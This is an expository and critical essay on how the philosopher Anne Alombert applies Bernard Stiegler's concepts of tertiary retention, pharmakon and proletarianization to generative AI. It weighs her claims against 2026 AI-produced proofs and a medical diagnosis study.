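# Anne Alombert's use of Bernard Stiegler's concepts to analyse artificial intelligence

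## Tertiary retention, or memory recorded in objects

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher who writes about how digital technologies, particularly generative AI, affect people's minds and shared culture. She teaches contemporary French philosophy at Université Paris 8. Many of her concepts come from Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a philosopher of technology who held that human memory and thought depend on technical objects and change with them.

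*Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project* (Bishop, 2022) describes Stiegler as also an educator and community organizer, and Alombert worked with him on practical projects as well as theory. From 2016 to 2020, according to her Université Paris 8 staff profile, *Anne Alombert*, she helped to design a research programme that he directed in Plaine Commune, a group of towns on the northern edge of Paris. She also co-wrote *Bifurquer* (2020), a collective book that Stiegler edited with the Internation collective before his death in August 2020. Bishop and Ross write in *Technics, Time and the Internation* that the collective addressed the gap between the goals of the Paris climate agreement and the actual cuts in emissions.

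In 2023 Alombert published *Schizophrénie numérique* and *Penser l'humain et la technique*, a study of Jacques Derrida and Gilbert Simondon. *Le capital que je ne suis pas !*, which she wrote with the economist Gaël Giraud, followed in 2024. In 2025 she published *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity"), her book on generative AI, and *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler*, which, judging by its subtitle, moves from the philosophy of technics to political ecology. According to Université Paris 8, she served from 2021 to 2025 on the Conseil national du numérique, a body that advised the French government on digital policy.

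### The melody heard twice

Stiegler's account of memory starts from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and his example of a melody. To hear a melody rather than separate notes, a listener has to hold on to the note that has just sounded while hearing the next one. Husserl called this primary retention. Secondary retention is ordinary recollection, such as remembering the tune the next day. Stiegler adds tertiary retention, which is memory recorded in an object, such as a text, a disc or a database. The mind also anticipates what comes next, based on what it has retained, and this anticipation is called protention.

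Stiegler thinks the third kind of retention changes how the other two work. In *Organology of Dreams and Archi-Cinema*, Stiegler (2014) argues that a listener never retains everything in the passing sound, and that past experience selects what is kept. His evidence is the phonograph, which he dates to 1877. Before then, a listener who noticed something new at a second performance could attribute it to the players. A record plays back identically, yet people still hear it differently the second time, so the difference must come from them. "From one audition to the next the ear is not the same," he writes (quoted in Blue Labyrinths, 2015). The media theorist Mark B. N. Hansen considers the benefit methodological, because only recording lets a mind compare two experiences of the same thing and see how memory of the first has shaped the second.

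According to Stiegler, hearing a disc a second time may trigger habitual expectations, which he calls stereotypes. The listener then notices the piece a little less each time and eventually stops hearing it. But the same disc may instead touch something unsettled in the listener's past, in which case the listener finds more in it with every repetition.

### Why Alombert says intelligence was always artificial

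Exteriorization means placing memory, skill or thought in technical objects outside the body. Stiegler takes the idea from the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished three kinds of memory: the genetic memory of the species, the memory of the individual, and the memory carried by tools. The third kind appeared about two million years ago. A flint keeps a trace of the gestures that made it, though nobody made it to record them. Cave paintings, some thirty thousand years old, are among the first objects made to hold mental contents. Organology is Stiegler's study of how three sorts of organ shape one another through this history: living organs such as the brain, technical instruments, and social organizations.

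Alombert concludes from this that intelligence has always been artificial, from knapped flint to ChatGPT. She says so in *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a June 2026 discussion with Henri Verdier, formerly France's ambassador for digital affairs, and the entrepreneur and essayist Philippe Lemoine. She sees no purely human intelligence to compare with a machine's, so she considers ranking the two a badly posed question. She likens asking whether an algorithmic system is stupid or intelligent to asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She thinks we should be interested instead in the relation between minds and their digital surroundings.

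She also has a political reason. She argues that such comparisons usually present a human being as a device that turns inputs into outputs, and that if people are only calculating machines, there is no obvious reason not to replace them.

The premise is hard to dispute, since a mathematician without notation would not get far, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Even if every human thinker is a person with tools, we can still compare that arrangement with a system that works for days with nobody guiding each step. Nothing in organology rules this out, because the comparison is between two technical arrangements and does not involve "pure" human intelligence. The political worry is a reason to examine who is making the comparison and why, but it does not show that the comparison is meaningless. Alombert soon makes a comparison of her own, saying that only humans have the power to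 break with automatisms and create something new, improbable and singular. She calls interpretation and decision activities that nobody can automate. She therefore seems to object to ranking by results rather than to comparison itself.

### Is a language model a tertiary retention?

On Stiegler's broadest definition, a language model is a tertiary retention, because he counts technical objects in general as supports of memory. For the narrower sense, the difference between a model and a book matters. A book preserves a trace that somebody left in it, whereas a model uses what remains of an enormous number of traces to compute sequences that nobody wrote. *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, Longo's chapter in a volume that Alombert co-edits, explains that for a run of words W1 to Wn−1, the model computes the probability P(Wn | W1, ..., Wn−1) of each candidate for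 the next word, and the system then picks one. Always taking the likeliest word would give the same answer to the same question every time, so developers have the system choose at random among the likeliest few.

That last detail breaks the parallel with the phonograph. Stiegler could trace the difference between two hearings to the listener because the record stayed the same. Put the same question to a chatbot twice and the text itself differs, so the reader has lost the fixed object against which to notice a change in themselves. (A saved answer is a tertiary retention like any other, and anyone can reread it.)

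Nony (2024), in *Proletarianization of the Mind*, proposes dividing tertiary retention into two types. People make the first on purpose, as when they write a note to read later. Machines make the second when applications collect data for other computers to analyse, often before the people concerned know that the data exist. The distinction fits tracking data well, but a language model has features of both types, since people wrote most of its training text and read much of its output.

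Alombert argues that people now externalise more than memory. In her February 2025 essay *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, she contrasts generative AI with writing as Plato discussed it. The Greeks risked delegating their memory to written texts, whereas the user of ChatGPT delegates expression, which draws on both memory and imagination. By June 2026 she speaks of the automation of the symbolic itself. She grants that the alphabet, the typewriter and the word processor were already automatisms of a kind, but she sees a leap in systems that can produce content that at least looks symbolic without any act of interpretation, because one AI can write the prompt for a second, whose text prompts a third, and so on indefinitely. She adds that she has trouble finding the right description for this.

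Alombert presents the change as a break with Plato's case. It is a smaller break with Stiegler than it may seem, because he had already gone beyond memory in the narrow sense. Nony quotes him placing artificial intelligence in the domain of "the nervous system's exteriorization".

Alombert argues that a machine that produces language does not do what a speaker does, drawing on Simondon, the philosopher of technical objects on whom Stiegler also drew. As she explains to Verdier and Lemoine, Simondon warned against judging by simulation and took the pocket calculator as his example. A person and a calculator arrive at the same sum, but people are not electronic and do not even use the same system of numerals. The matching result is no evidence that the operations are the same, so one has to study what goes on inside. Alombert concludes that it is an abuse of language to say a language model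 "speaks", because speakers existed long before these formal models and do not use them to speak.

The argument is right that equal results do not prove equal operations. But a result produced by a different operation is not necessarily worse or derivative, as the calculator's correct sum shows.

Ekin Erkan's 2020 article *A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept* also starts from Simondon's advice to look inside the machine, and uses it to object to Stiegler's whole approach, though not to Alombert's work specifically. The journal retracted the article and republished a corrected version in November 2021, after a complaint about passages too close to other work. Erkan contends that theories which treat media as extensions of the mind cannot demystify deep learning, because they describe what a device does to its user and treat its inner working as stimulus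 and response. Erkan also takes up Hansen's complaint that Stiegler's model of anticipation draws on a fixed stock of past possibilities, while predictive systems keep integrating present data. Erkan's test case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose moves surprised master players.

AlphaGo Zero illustrates the point more sharply than Erkan does, since it learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. If exteriorization moves something from inside people to outside them, it is not clear what moved here, apart from the rules of Go and the engineers' skill. Language models fit Stiegler's account more easily, because they start from human writing. A defender can also reply that organology should not be faulted for failing to explain how a network finds a move, because it aims to explain what techniques do to people. That reply works as long as the conclusions are about people.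 But Alombert also draws conclusions about what the machines can produce, and for those she needs an account of how they work.

### From the probable to the same

Alombert argues that predictive language models eliminate singularity, meaning whatever is unique and unpredictable in a person, a work or a style. A model computes the most likely sequence of signs from past texts, so rare expressions drop out. Users then adopt what the system offers, as they do when they accept a spelling correction or let the phone finish a message. Alombert calls the prediction performative because it helps to bring about what it predicts. Generated text also enters the data on which companies train later models, which repeat the operation on material that is already average. She thinks the loss is serious because cultures change through singular departures, such as a new style of painting, a new theorem, a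 new philosophical concept, or new ways of cooking or playing football.

Lemoine questions her on the first step, arguing that meteorologists model a storm without claiming to know every physical law behind it, and that everyone counts their forecast as science if it rains when they said it would. Lemoine asks why it is any different to predict that "chose" will follow the words "ce n'est pas la même". Alombert answers that language technologies also produce the linguistic behaviour they predict, because people write with them every day, whereas weather forecasts do not produce storms. She adds that prediction works on large numbers. One can predict that 99 people in a hundred will go to work, but not that one man, after a nightmare or because he can no longer stand his boss, will stay at home and perhaps change his life.

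This is a good reply to Lemoine because it shows why a forecast of language, unlike a forecast of weather, can change what it predicts. It does not establish how much the language changes, or in which direction. The argument here mixes two claims, one about what models can produce and one about what people do with the output.

### A new theorem

Alombert states her claim about models most plainly in the 2025 essay, where she writes that algorithmic automata generate no novelty because they compute the probable. Even without looking at models' results, the inference has a gap. Probability attaches to each next word in its context, and an unusual context makes unusual continuations likely. A series of likely steps can also produce a sequence nobody has written before. With only two plausible options at each of a hundred steps, there are 2^100 possible sequences, about 10^30, and people have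 written down almost none of them. Developers also train current models further by rewarding success at tasks, which moves their output away from the frequencies in the original texts.

The results of autumn 2026 settle the question for mathematics. One is the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials that take a string of n zeros and ones and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is roughly how far the value moves, on average, when that bit flips. According to the conjecture, as stated in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), if such a polynomial has degree d and its values vary by a fixed amount, some bit has influence of at least one over a fixed power of d, however long the string is. This matters for quantum computing because a quantum algorithm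 that reads its input T times answers "yes" with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the algorithm by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until what remains hardly varies. So for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers have no exponential advantage in the number of readings on most inputs.

A start-up, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), produced the proof. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. It also reports that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Four researchers who had settled a special case that August read the proof and judged that it "draws on and extends several lines of work".

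Alombert includes a new theorem in her list of singular novelties. This one builds on older ideas, and PSI names several of the people they came from. That does not disqualify it, because Alombert defines real invention as an original interpretation of the past that departs from the norm or from majority opinion. She could object that the proof merely confirmed what experts already believed, which is largely true of this conjecture but not of another result from the same month. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Over the decades he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2.

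Longo offers a stronger defence. He accepts that models produce unpredictable forms but denies that this is creativity, since hurricanes are also unpredictable and always new. In his view, human novelty comes from meaning, and so from a body, a history and the taking of risks. Proving more theorems would not refute this distinction, because it concerns where novelty comes from. Two of his other claims are easier to test. The first is that every new proof requires the invention of new concepts and structures. Either the PSI system invented some, or the claim is false. The second is that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because these need chains of connections too long for current methods. The AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*),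 so length, at least, is no longer the obstacle.

Alombert could not have taken these proofs into account, since her essay is from February 2025 and the 2026 conversation took place months before them. In the conversation, she speaks mostly of a risk that singularities will vanish. She could also reply that the novelty belongs to the whole arrangement of minds, instruments and institutions, since people posed the conjecture, developed the earlier ideas, built the system and chose the problem. That reply would be more faithful to Stiegler than the sentence about automata, but she could then no longer say that the machine's part in the arrangement generates nothing new.

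Her remark about production without interpretation fits the episode better. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and according to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, no human appeared to have understood more than a few of the proofs yet, if any. Some had Lean certificates, so their verification, which Alombert thought automated text would skip, was automatic, while human understanding lagged behind. Human experts soon understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and wrote an exposition of it for others.

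### Do users conform?

None of this bears on her claim about users, since a laboratory can obtain an unexpected theorem while millions of people send each other nearly identical letters. Alombert bases her argument for conformity on the mechanism and on everyday cases such as autocorrection. She also cites a paper in *Nature* on the decline in quality when developers train models on generated content, but that is evidence about models. Testing the claim about people would require comparing writers who work on the same task with and without suggestions, measuring how much their texts resemble one another, and checking later whether the resemblance persists once the suggestions stop.

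Such a test would have to separate the effect of how a program chooses its suggestions from the effect of how readily people accept them. Suppose 40 per cent of people close a letter with a certain formula, and a program always suggests that formula because it is the most common. If half of all writers accept the suggestion and the rest carry on as before, the share rises to 70 per cent. If the program instead suggests each formula as often as people already use it, and half the writers still accept its suggestions, the share stays at 40 per cent on average, though a rare formula may die out by chance. The pressure towards uniformity therefore comes from favouring the most common option and from how readily people accept it, not from prediction alone.

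Alombert has a point on the first count, since the sampling methods Longo describes cut off the least likely words at each step. On the second, Stiegler's account of repetition is less one-sided than hers. He holds that the same recorded object can turn a listener's expectations into habit or provoke something new, depending on the memories the listener brings to it. This contrast comes from comparing the two texts, and Alombert does not present it as a disagreement. Stiegler's account gives a reason to measure writers separately, because one person may accept a suggestion without reading it, while the same suggestion may make another delete the sentence and start again.

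## AI as pharmakon, both remedy and poison

Long before people could accept a program's suggestions unread, Plato worried about readers who repeat texts without understanding them. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells an Egyptian story in which the god Theuth offers his invention, writing, to King Thamus as a remedy for memory, since a text can preserve what people know after they forget it or die. Thamus answers that writing will instead weaken memory, because people who rely on it will stop exercising their own. Theuth's word for writing is *pharmakon*, Greek for a drug, which can mean either a remedy or a poison.

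Alombert finds three dangers in the passage. Memory weakens, culture stops developing because people repeat stored knowledge instead of reinterpreting it, and sophists gain power over minds by reciting persuasive speeches that they neither wrote nor understood. She sees all three again in generative AI, with industrial disinformation replacing the sophists. In a 2026 discussion with colleagues, she added a fourth danger, general distrust. Someone who can no longer tell generated material from certified material may stop believing anything, which makes them impossible to deceive but also hard to have much of an exchange with.

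The parallel is loose in places. Plato's king speaks of forgetting and a false show of wisdom, and Alombert adds the point about cultural development. Socrates also complains that a written text, when questioned, only repeats itself. This complaint does not apply to a chatbot, which answers further questions, though its fluency may make the show of wisdom more convincing. The proofs checked in Lean show that Alombert goes too far when she writes that generated texts have no relation to truth.

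Jacques Derrida, who taught Stiegler, built his 1968 essay "Plato's Pharmacy" on the Greek word *pharmakon*, which can mean both "remedy" and "poison". A translator who picks one meaning removes the ambiguity, so Derrida suggested "drug". He also argued that Plato could not escape the defects of writing by turning to living speech. Stiegler agreed, but in a 2020 interview with the political scientists Felix Heidenreich and Florian Weber-Stein, which *The Montréal Review* reprinted in 2024 as *Bernard Stiegler: Elements of Pharmacology*, he complained that Derrida had nothing positive to say about the pharmakon. For Stiegler, the decisive question is how to turn a poison into a remedy, and he calls the attempt to answer it pharmacology.

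Stiegler also extended the concept from writing to every technique, and then to almost everything else. He says that a spouse or a theory can be a pharmakon. Marx's theory is a remedy for a Marxist who uses it to find a way through the world, but it becomes toxic if it hardens into ideology, even though the theory itself has not changed.

### How a pharmakon differs from a tool

Stiegler uses "pharmakon" to refer to a relationship, whereas "tool" refers to an object. He is replying to the common view that a tool is neutral and its effects depend on whether people use it well or badly. Years of working with a hammer change a mason's body and mind, but the same hammer may not have changed an unskilled labourer who holds it.

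Alombert (2025) also argues, in *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*, that the political ideologies, economic pressures and technical choices that go into making digital devices shape what users can do with them. Even a careful reader, for example, cannot check a source that the interface does not show.

Alombert holds that there is no pure augmentation, because the feature that helps is often the one that harms. Writing, for example, spares people the effort of remembering, so their memory gets less exercise. A pharmakon is therefore poorly suited to cost-benefit analysis, in which the analyst lists harms and benefits separately and hopes to remove the harms. A technique can also change the person judging it, so that someone who has drafted every letter with a chatbot for ten years may no longer miss what they have lost.

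Pharmacology has to compare quantities, because calling one system more toxic than another, as Alombert does, requires estimating how much each one helps and harms. Stiegler's criterion is knowledge, which for him includes practical know-how as well as science. He contrasts uses that build up complexity with uses that destroy it, as heroin destroys the brain's capacity to produce its own substances. This gives an investigator something to look for but no unit of measurement.

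### Why Alombert calls commercial generative AI a poison

Her argument has four steps:

1. Algorithmic technology is ambivalent, and can either support people's thinking or take its place.
2. The functions of a particular system depend on its makers' business model and political ideology.
3. The companies that dominate generative AI design it to make users dependent and to extract data, culture and natural resources.
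4. Generative AI, as these companies now deploy it, therefore acts as a poison.

On extraction, she points to companies that take material from Wikipedia, newspaper sites and digitised books without paying for its renewal. She also mentions data centres that need large amounts of water, sometimes in drought-prone regions, citing Meta in Spain and Google in Uruguay. She says that private firms try to create dependence to raise their market value.

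The third step is the weakest, partly because it joins two harms that fall on different people. Extraction wrongs authors and uses up shared resources, while dependence harms users. Either harm can occur without the other. A company could, for example, pay every author and still sell a product that leaves its customers less able to think. Alombert also has to show that firms profit from weakening people's abilities, not just that they want customers to come back, since firms that help their customers want that too. This is plausible for a service that is funded by advertising and earns more the longer people stay, but less so when a business buys software for a set task and can check the results.

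Lemoine objects to the title of Alombert's book, *De la bêtise artificielle*. He says that the opening pages treat AI as a pharmakon, and that everything about a pharmakon is a matter of proportion. He therefore asks why she drops this nuance in the title and presents AI as a poison from the start.

Alombert says she chose a provocative title to counter people who offer AI as a solution to everything. They propose conversational agents for the epidemic of loneliness, and chatbots and companion robots for shortages of teachers or care workers. By *bêtise* (stupidity), she means a collective loss of meaning, which she already sees in the mediocre AI-generated material flooding music platforms and scientific journals.

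Alombert considers the technology itself pharmacological, but she says that generative AI as the large companies deploy it rests on an "intrinsically toxic" industrial and economic model. She thinks an ambivalent technology becomes a poison when private actors who seek only profit appropriate it at the population's expense, and that this is happening now.

### Can anything be intrinsically toxic?

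The phrase is awkward for a follower of Stiegler, who told his interviewers that "no pharmakon is bad per se", not even the atomic bomb. When they suggested that caffeine and heroin differ in themselves, however people use them, Stiegler replied that the effects depend on circumstances and that no ontology of pharmaka is possible, meaning that nobody can sort them into good and bad by their nature.

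Alombert has a defence, because she calls the industrial model toxic, not the technology. In *The Politics of Digital Pharmacology*, Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2022) similarly argue that Stiegler never considers a technology inherently harmful, only the forms of life in which people embed it. He also blamed the internet's problems on "computational capitalism", not on the network.

Stiegler found remedies even in commercial products. He often used Google Translate because he spoke no Chinese, and he noted that it let him address people he otherwise could not but flattened the nuances of what he said. He also thought that filling in a Facebook profile could make users reflect more on their social ties. Alombert similarly grants that AI may help people who struggle with a language or a style, and she would encourage students who load a course into a model and have it coach them.

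Given those concessions, "intrinsically toxic" makes better sense as a claim that the harm follows from how the companies earn money, so more careful users would not remove it. It cannot mean that the services do only harm. This reading is compatible with Stiegler. Alombert's unqualified statement that the technology "becomes a poison" still goes further than he did, though she does not point out this difference.

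### A chatbot and a search tool

Alombert's best argument for looking at design comes from software she helped make. With a developer and colleagues in information and communication science, she worked on a small tool for searching video collections. It automatically transcribes the soundtrack, so a researcher can type a keyword, find where a speaker uses it, and go directly to that moment in the recording. Alombert points out that in the age of television, anyone looking for one remark had to watch the whole programme.

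Alombert compares this search tool with a chatbot that answers every question in a stereotyped way, gives no sources, and so does the user's research for them. Machine learning can serve either purpose. The search tool leads people to what somebody said and leaves them to interpret it, while the chatbot supplies the interpretation. Alombert concludes that a technology's ambivalence lies in its functions as well as its uses. This improves on the advice to "use AI responsibly", because even a responsible user can't check an answer that gives no sources.

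By Alombert's own principles, however, the search tool must also have a toxic side. Someone who jumps to a keyword can quote one sentence without hearing the qualification that came ten minutes earlier, and a transcription error can hide a passage from a researcher who trusts the search. A chatbot can supply links to its sources, and Alombert proposes that users should have access to sources by default. It is therefore more useful to contrast functions that a developer can add or remove than to contrast two kinds of product.

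### Would a public chatbot be less toxic?

The two tools also differ in ownership. Alombert says that private firms develop the chatbot to create dependence, while public institutions develop the search tool to increase culture and collective intelligence. Since function and owner change together, the example cannot show how much each contributes. A case in which a ministry took over a commercial chatbot and left every function unchanged would isolate the effect of ownership.

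Ministry ownership might improve some things, since the ministry would have no shareholders to please and no need to sell advertising, and voters could demand to know how the system works. But a student who asked the system for a finished essay would still delegate the same work to it. If the harm comes from receiving ready-made answers, a change of owner would not reduce it.

Public bodies do not always share Alombert's aims. She opens her 2025 article with *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a plan the French government launched on 1 July of that year to spread AI among companies, promising a 20 per cent productivity gain. She contrasts the slogan with Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "dare to know". A government that promotes AI for the sake of competitiveness could well build a public chatbot for the same reason. Wikipedia, one of her favourite examples, belongs to neither a state nor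 a profit-seeking company. Ownership matters because it determines who chooses a technology's functions and what happens when revenue conflicts with users' interests, but no form of ownership guarantees that the owner will choose well.

The reverse case, a profit-seeking company with a highly beneficial system, is harder for her. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*, and Microsoft AI summarised the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

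These results are hard to reconcile with Stiegler's remark that one can address a medical question only through the judgement of a doctor or a group of doctors, and not by calculation alone. However MAI-DxO chooses its tests, it found the right diagnosis far more often than the people exercising judgement. Someone still has to decide with the patient which treatment is worth its side effects, and Stiegler's point applies better to that decision.

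The study also counts against any general rule that private profit turns an ambivalent technology into a poison. It does not show that commercial chatbots are harmless, since they are used for a different task, and it does not measure what happens to doctors who come to rely on such a system. In Plato's story, the same person gains the text and suffers the weaker memory, whereas in medicine the patient gets the better diagnosis and the doctor may lose the skill. A hospital could therefore have good reason to accept the loss, provided that somebody can still notice when the system is wrong.

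Alombert says that drug companies study side effects before they put a product on the mass market, and asks why digital companies do not do the same. Her comparison favours regulation rather than public ownership. Drug companies are private and seek profit, but mandatory testing and an authority that can refuse approval protect patients.

### Adopting a technology

Stiegler calls a good relationship to a technique adoption, as opposed to adaptation. His example is morphine, which an experienced person can take for a short time at the right dose to relieve pain, whereas an inexperienced person simply adapts to it and may become addicted. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein describe the same contrast for whole societies, which adopt a new technique when people make it their own and build institutions around it, and adapt when minds and institutions merely react to it.

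Alombert also contrasts adoption with outright rejection. People now live among digital media, so she does not see refusing them as a solution, but she also opposes accepting whatever services Silicon Valley provides. For her, adoption involves both limits and invention, because a society has to slow the spread of disruptive products to gain time to design others that suit its needs. Stiegler also saw speed as the main obstacle. He said that alcohol took centuries to spread through America, whereas smartphones changed the world within a few years.

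It is often hard to tell adoption from adaptation. When his interviewers raised this, Stiegler agreed that it was a tricky craft and compared it to casuistry, the Jesuit practice of settling difficult questions case by case. He even doubted that bebop would have been possible without heroin. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone can call their own habits adoption and other people's adaptation unless it comes with some account of which abilities people gain or lose.

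### Small models, shared platforms and a common fund

Alombert would abandon the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which she considers economically, ecologically and socially unsustainable. She prefers small models that run locally, learn from controlled data and automate specific tasks that people have chosen collectively. She gives the example of the artist Judith Deschamps, who trained a language model on her conversations with elderly people to help them tell their stories despite illness. In this project, text generation supports people's expression instead of replacing it, so it is not the problem in itself.

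Lemoine is also hopeful about small models, and notes that one with three to seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) can run on a personal computer. But he also mentions distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model uses little energy on a laptop, yet it still depends on the data and electricity used to train the large one. Small models may also be unable to do some worthwhile tasks. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof, for example, depended on a leading company's model.

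Her second remedy is contributory technology, systems that connect people and support their own knowledge and judgement. On Wikipedia, contributors debate and correct one another's articles under shared rules. Pol.is lets large numbers of citizens deliberate on proposals and find points of agreement between opposed groups, and Entourage and BipPop connect volunteers with isolated people. Tournesol, which recommends videos, is another example. Alombert calls these platforms truly innovative because they make new practices possible, whereas people could already write novels and recipes before ChatGPT. Whether a technology makes new practices possible is a good test, but generative AI now passes it in mathematics, where it has proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove.

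Alombert and Giraud propose that the large generative AI companies pay into a collective, democratically managed fund, which could finance good content, contributory platforms and collaborative algorithms. The proposal follows from their thesis in *Le capital que je ne suis pas* that capital first took over common natural resources and is now taking over human knowledge. Paying every author individually would be complicated, so the fund would compensate contributors as a group.

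Someone would have to decide how much each company owes the fund. In the French Digital Council's *Fostering the wealth of networks*, Alombert and the economist Joëlle Toledano call for an independent study of how much value the companies draw from other people's content, which could provide a basis for the sum. If contributions rise with the companies' revenue, there is a risk that Wikipedia and similar projects will have a financial interest in the growth of the industry they are meant to offer an alternative to. The fund would also address only extraction, so a company could pay its full share without changing its chatbot.

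These remedies rely more on law and public policy than Stiegler's did in the 2020 interview. He doubted that the national level was the right one and said he did not believe in "top-down pharmacology". His model was Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members recover by helping one another, and he was trying to apply it with families in the north of Paris. Alombert does not present this as a disagreement. The two approaches can work together, since a local group can teach parents about an app but cannot make a company change it.

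### Who chooses the values?

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with intended goals or values. Alombert agrees that it matters, but says people must first be able to agree on those values. A chatbot may conform perfectly to its maker's idea of morality and still be something a society should not give to teenagers. She would therefore discuss whether to deploy such a service, for whom and with what safeguards, before discussing how to align it. She fears that talk of moral alignment distracts from these political questions, and would rather align industrial development with ecological and democratic requirements.

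She is right that a company cannot decide by itself which values a system used by millions should follow. But full agreement is too much to ask, since democracies regularly make binding decisions without it. Even if citizens agreed unanimously that a system must never falsify its results, engineers would still have to work out how to ensure that it doesn't. Her small models and public tools would need that work as much as any commercial product.

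Jason Q. Han, a doctoral student in English at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, approves of Alombert's politics but states the conclusion more radically. In *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays by Anne Alombert*, a review of her essays in English translation, he credits her with moving the debate from what AI is to what it does, and with a political project of using AI to encourage thinking instead of making it routine. He holds that an emancipatory future for AI requires an end to both the profit motive and transhumanist libertarianism. Alombert's proposals are milder, and one of them, a fund that collects money from AI companies, depends on those companies having money to contribute.

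Han also quotes Simondon's warning that collective ownership of the means of production will reduce alienation only if it enables individuals to understand the technical objects they live with. This warning applies to both programmes. Alombert accepts it and wants schools to teach future citizens how their digital surroundings work and whose interests those surroundings serve.

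## The proletarianization of writing and speaking

In his warning, Simondon distinguishes owning machines from understanding them. Stiegler makes the same distinction in his concept of proletarianization, since he defines a proletarian as someone who has lost knowledge rather than property.

For Marx, proletarians own no means of production and so have to sell their labour. He also described how factory work deprives them of their skill. The result of a craftsman's work depends on how he guides his tool, whereas a factory worker feeds and watches a machine that sets the pace and method. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx added that machinery comes to embody the knowledge of a whole society, which the individual worker experiences as foreign.

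Stiegler defines proletarianization as the loss of knowledge that has passed into a machine and that its former holder cannot recover. The philosopher Gerald Moore explains in *Crediting Stiegler* that such technologies shape people without letting people reshape the technologies in return. A pianist also depends on a machine, but she masters it through practice and so develops as a musician.

Stiegler divides the history of proletarianization into three stages. In the nineteenth century, producers lost their know-how to machine tools. In the twentieth, consumers lost what he calls *savoir-vivre*, knowledge of how to live, as marketing and television supplied ready-made ways to eat, dress and spend an evening. In the present stage, the loss extends to everyone, including people who design systems and make decisions. His example is Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve,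 who testified to Congress in October 2008 about the financial crisis he had failed to foresee. Stiegler concluded that automated financial decision-making had proletarianized Greenspan.

Proletarianization is a loss of knowledge, and Greenspan's case shows that it can happen to someone who is neither poor nor out of work. An insurance officer who passes on a program's refusals without being able to check them has lost his craft, however well he is paid. A joiner who loses her job is not proletarianized in this sense, because she still has her craft. Nor is a lawyer who dictates her letters to a secretary, because she could still write them herself.

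The example is also hard to fit to Stiegler's definition, which requires that someone once had the knowledge they lost. It is not obvious that Greenspan, or anyone else, ever knew how to judge those risks without computers. And "cannot take back" is rarely literally true of one person, because most adults who have forgotten long division could relearn it in an afternoon. It is more often true of a trade, when the last people who know it retire without having taught anyone.

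### Handing over the sentence

In July 2025 Alombert extended the concept of proletarianization to expression. She argues that just as the machine tool took over know-how, the algorithmic machine now takes over knowing how to write and speak. She credits the general concept to Stiegler and cites the 2024 book she wrote with Giraud for the extension. Citéphilo's notice for her talk that November, *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), adds creating to writing and speaking.

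Her argument has three premises:

1. Writing and speaking are forms of knowledge that people keep only by practising them.
2. A chatbot does the formulating for its user.
3. A user who stops formulating becomes unable to do without the chatbot.

In support of the first, Alombert points out that writing always exercises the imagination, because nobody can write without picturing a reader, even one who doesn't exist.

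A calculator satisfies the first two premises, since mental arithmetic fades without practice and the calculator does the sum. But most people who learned multiplication at school can still do it slowly on paper. The third premise therefore fails for them, though it holds for someone who never learned.

Alombert accepts this and makes it a condition. In her discussion with Verdier and Lemoine, she says people should learn to count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they use a calculator, and to write with a pencil, apply rules of syntax and construct arguments before they write prompts. Verdier adds that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship. Her general rule, that a person must first retrace the whole development of a technology, is too demanding, since nobody learns cuneiform before using a keyboard. A narrower rule would be to teach users whatever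 they need to notice a bad result. Even then, the condition only ensures that people acquire the skill. If the first premise is right, someone who learned to write well at school and then stopped would still get worse.

The second premise is hard to apply to a skilled writer who edits a draft. Le Monde (2025) quotes Alombert as saying that the ChatGPT user decides nothing for themselves. But a journalist who asks for a draft, cuts half of it, corrects the facts and rewrites the opening has made many decisions. She has given up writing the first draft, which may be a real loss, because many writers discover what they think only by trying to phrase it. After ten years of editing, she may find it much harder to start from nothing but still recognize a bad sentence as well as ever. Expression involves several abilities, which Alombert treats as one, and a chatbot need not take over all of them.

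The concept fits worst when someone writes in a second language. Suppose a Polish engineer who knows her subject and writes well in Polish uses a chatbot to write a grant application in English. She has not lost her command of English to the machine, because she never had it. Alombert concedes that the technology can help such people, but warns that free versions may not stay free, that not everyone can pay for the best one, and that it would be better for societies themselves to become more inclusive. These are good reasons not to depend on a company, but they do not show a loss of knowledge. The danger for the engineer is that her English stops improving. If she reads and remembers the corrections, her English improves faster and the knowledge moves from the machine to her, which Stiegler's definition says does not happen.

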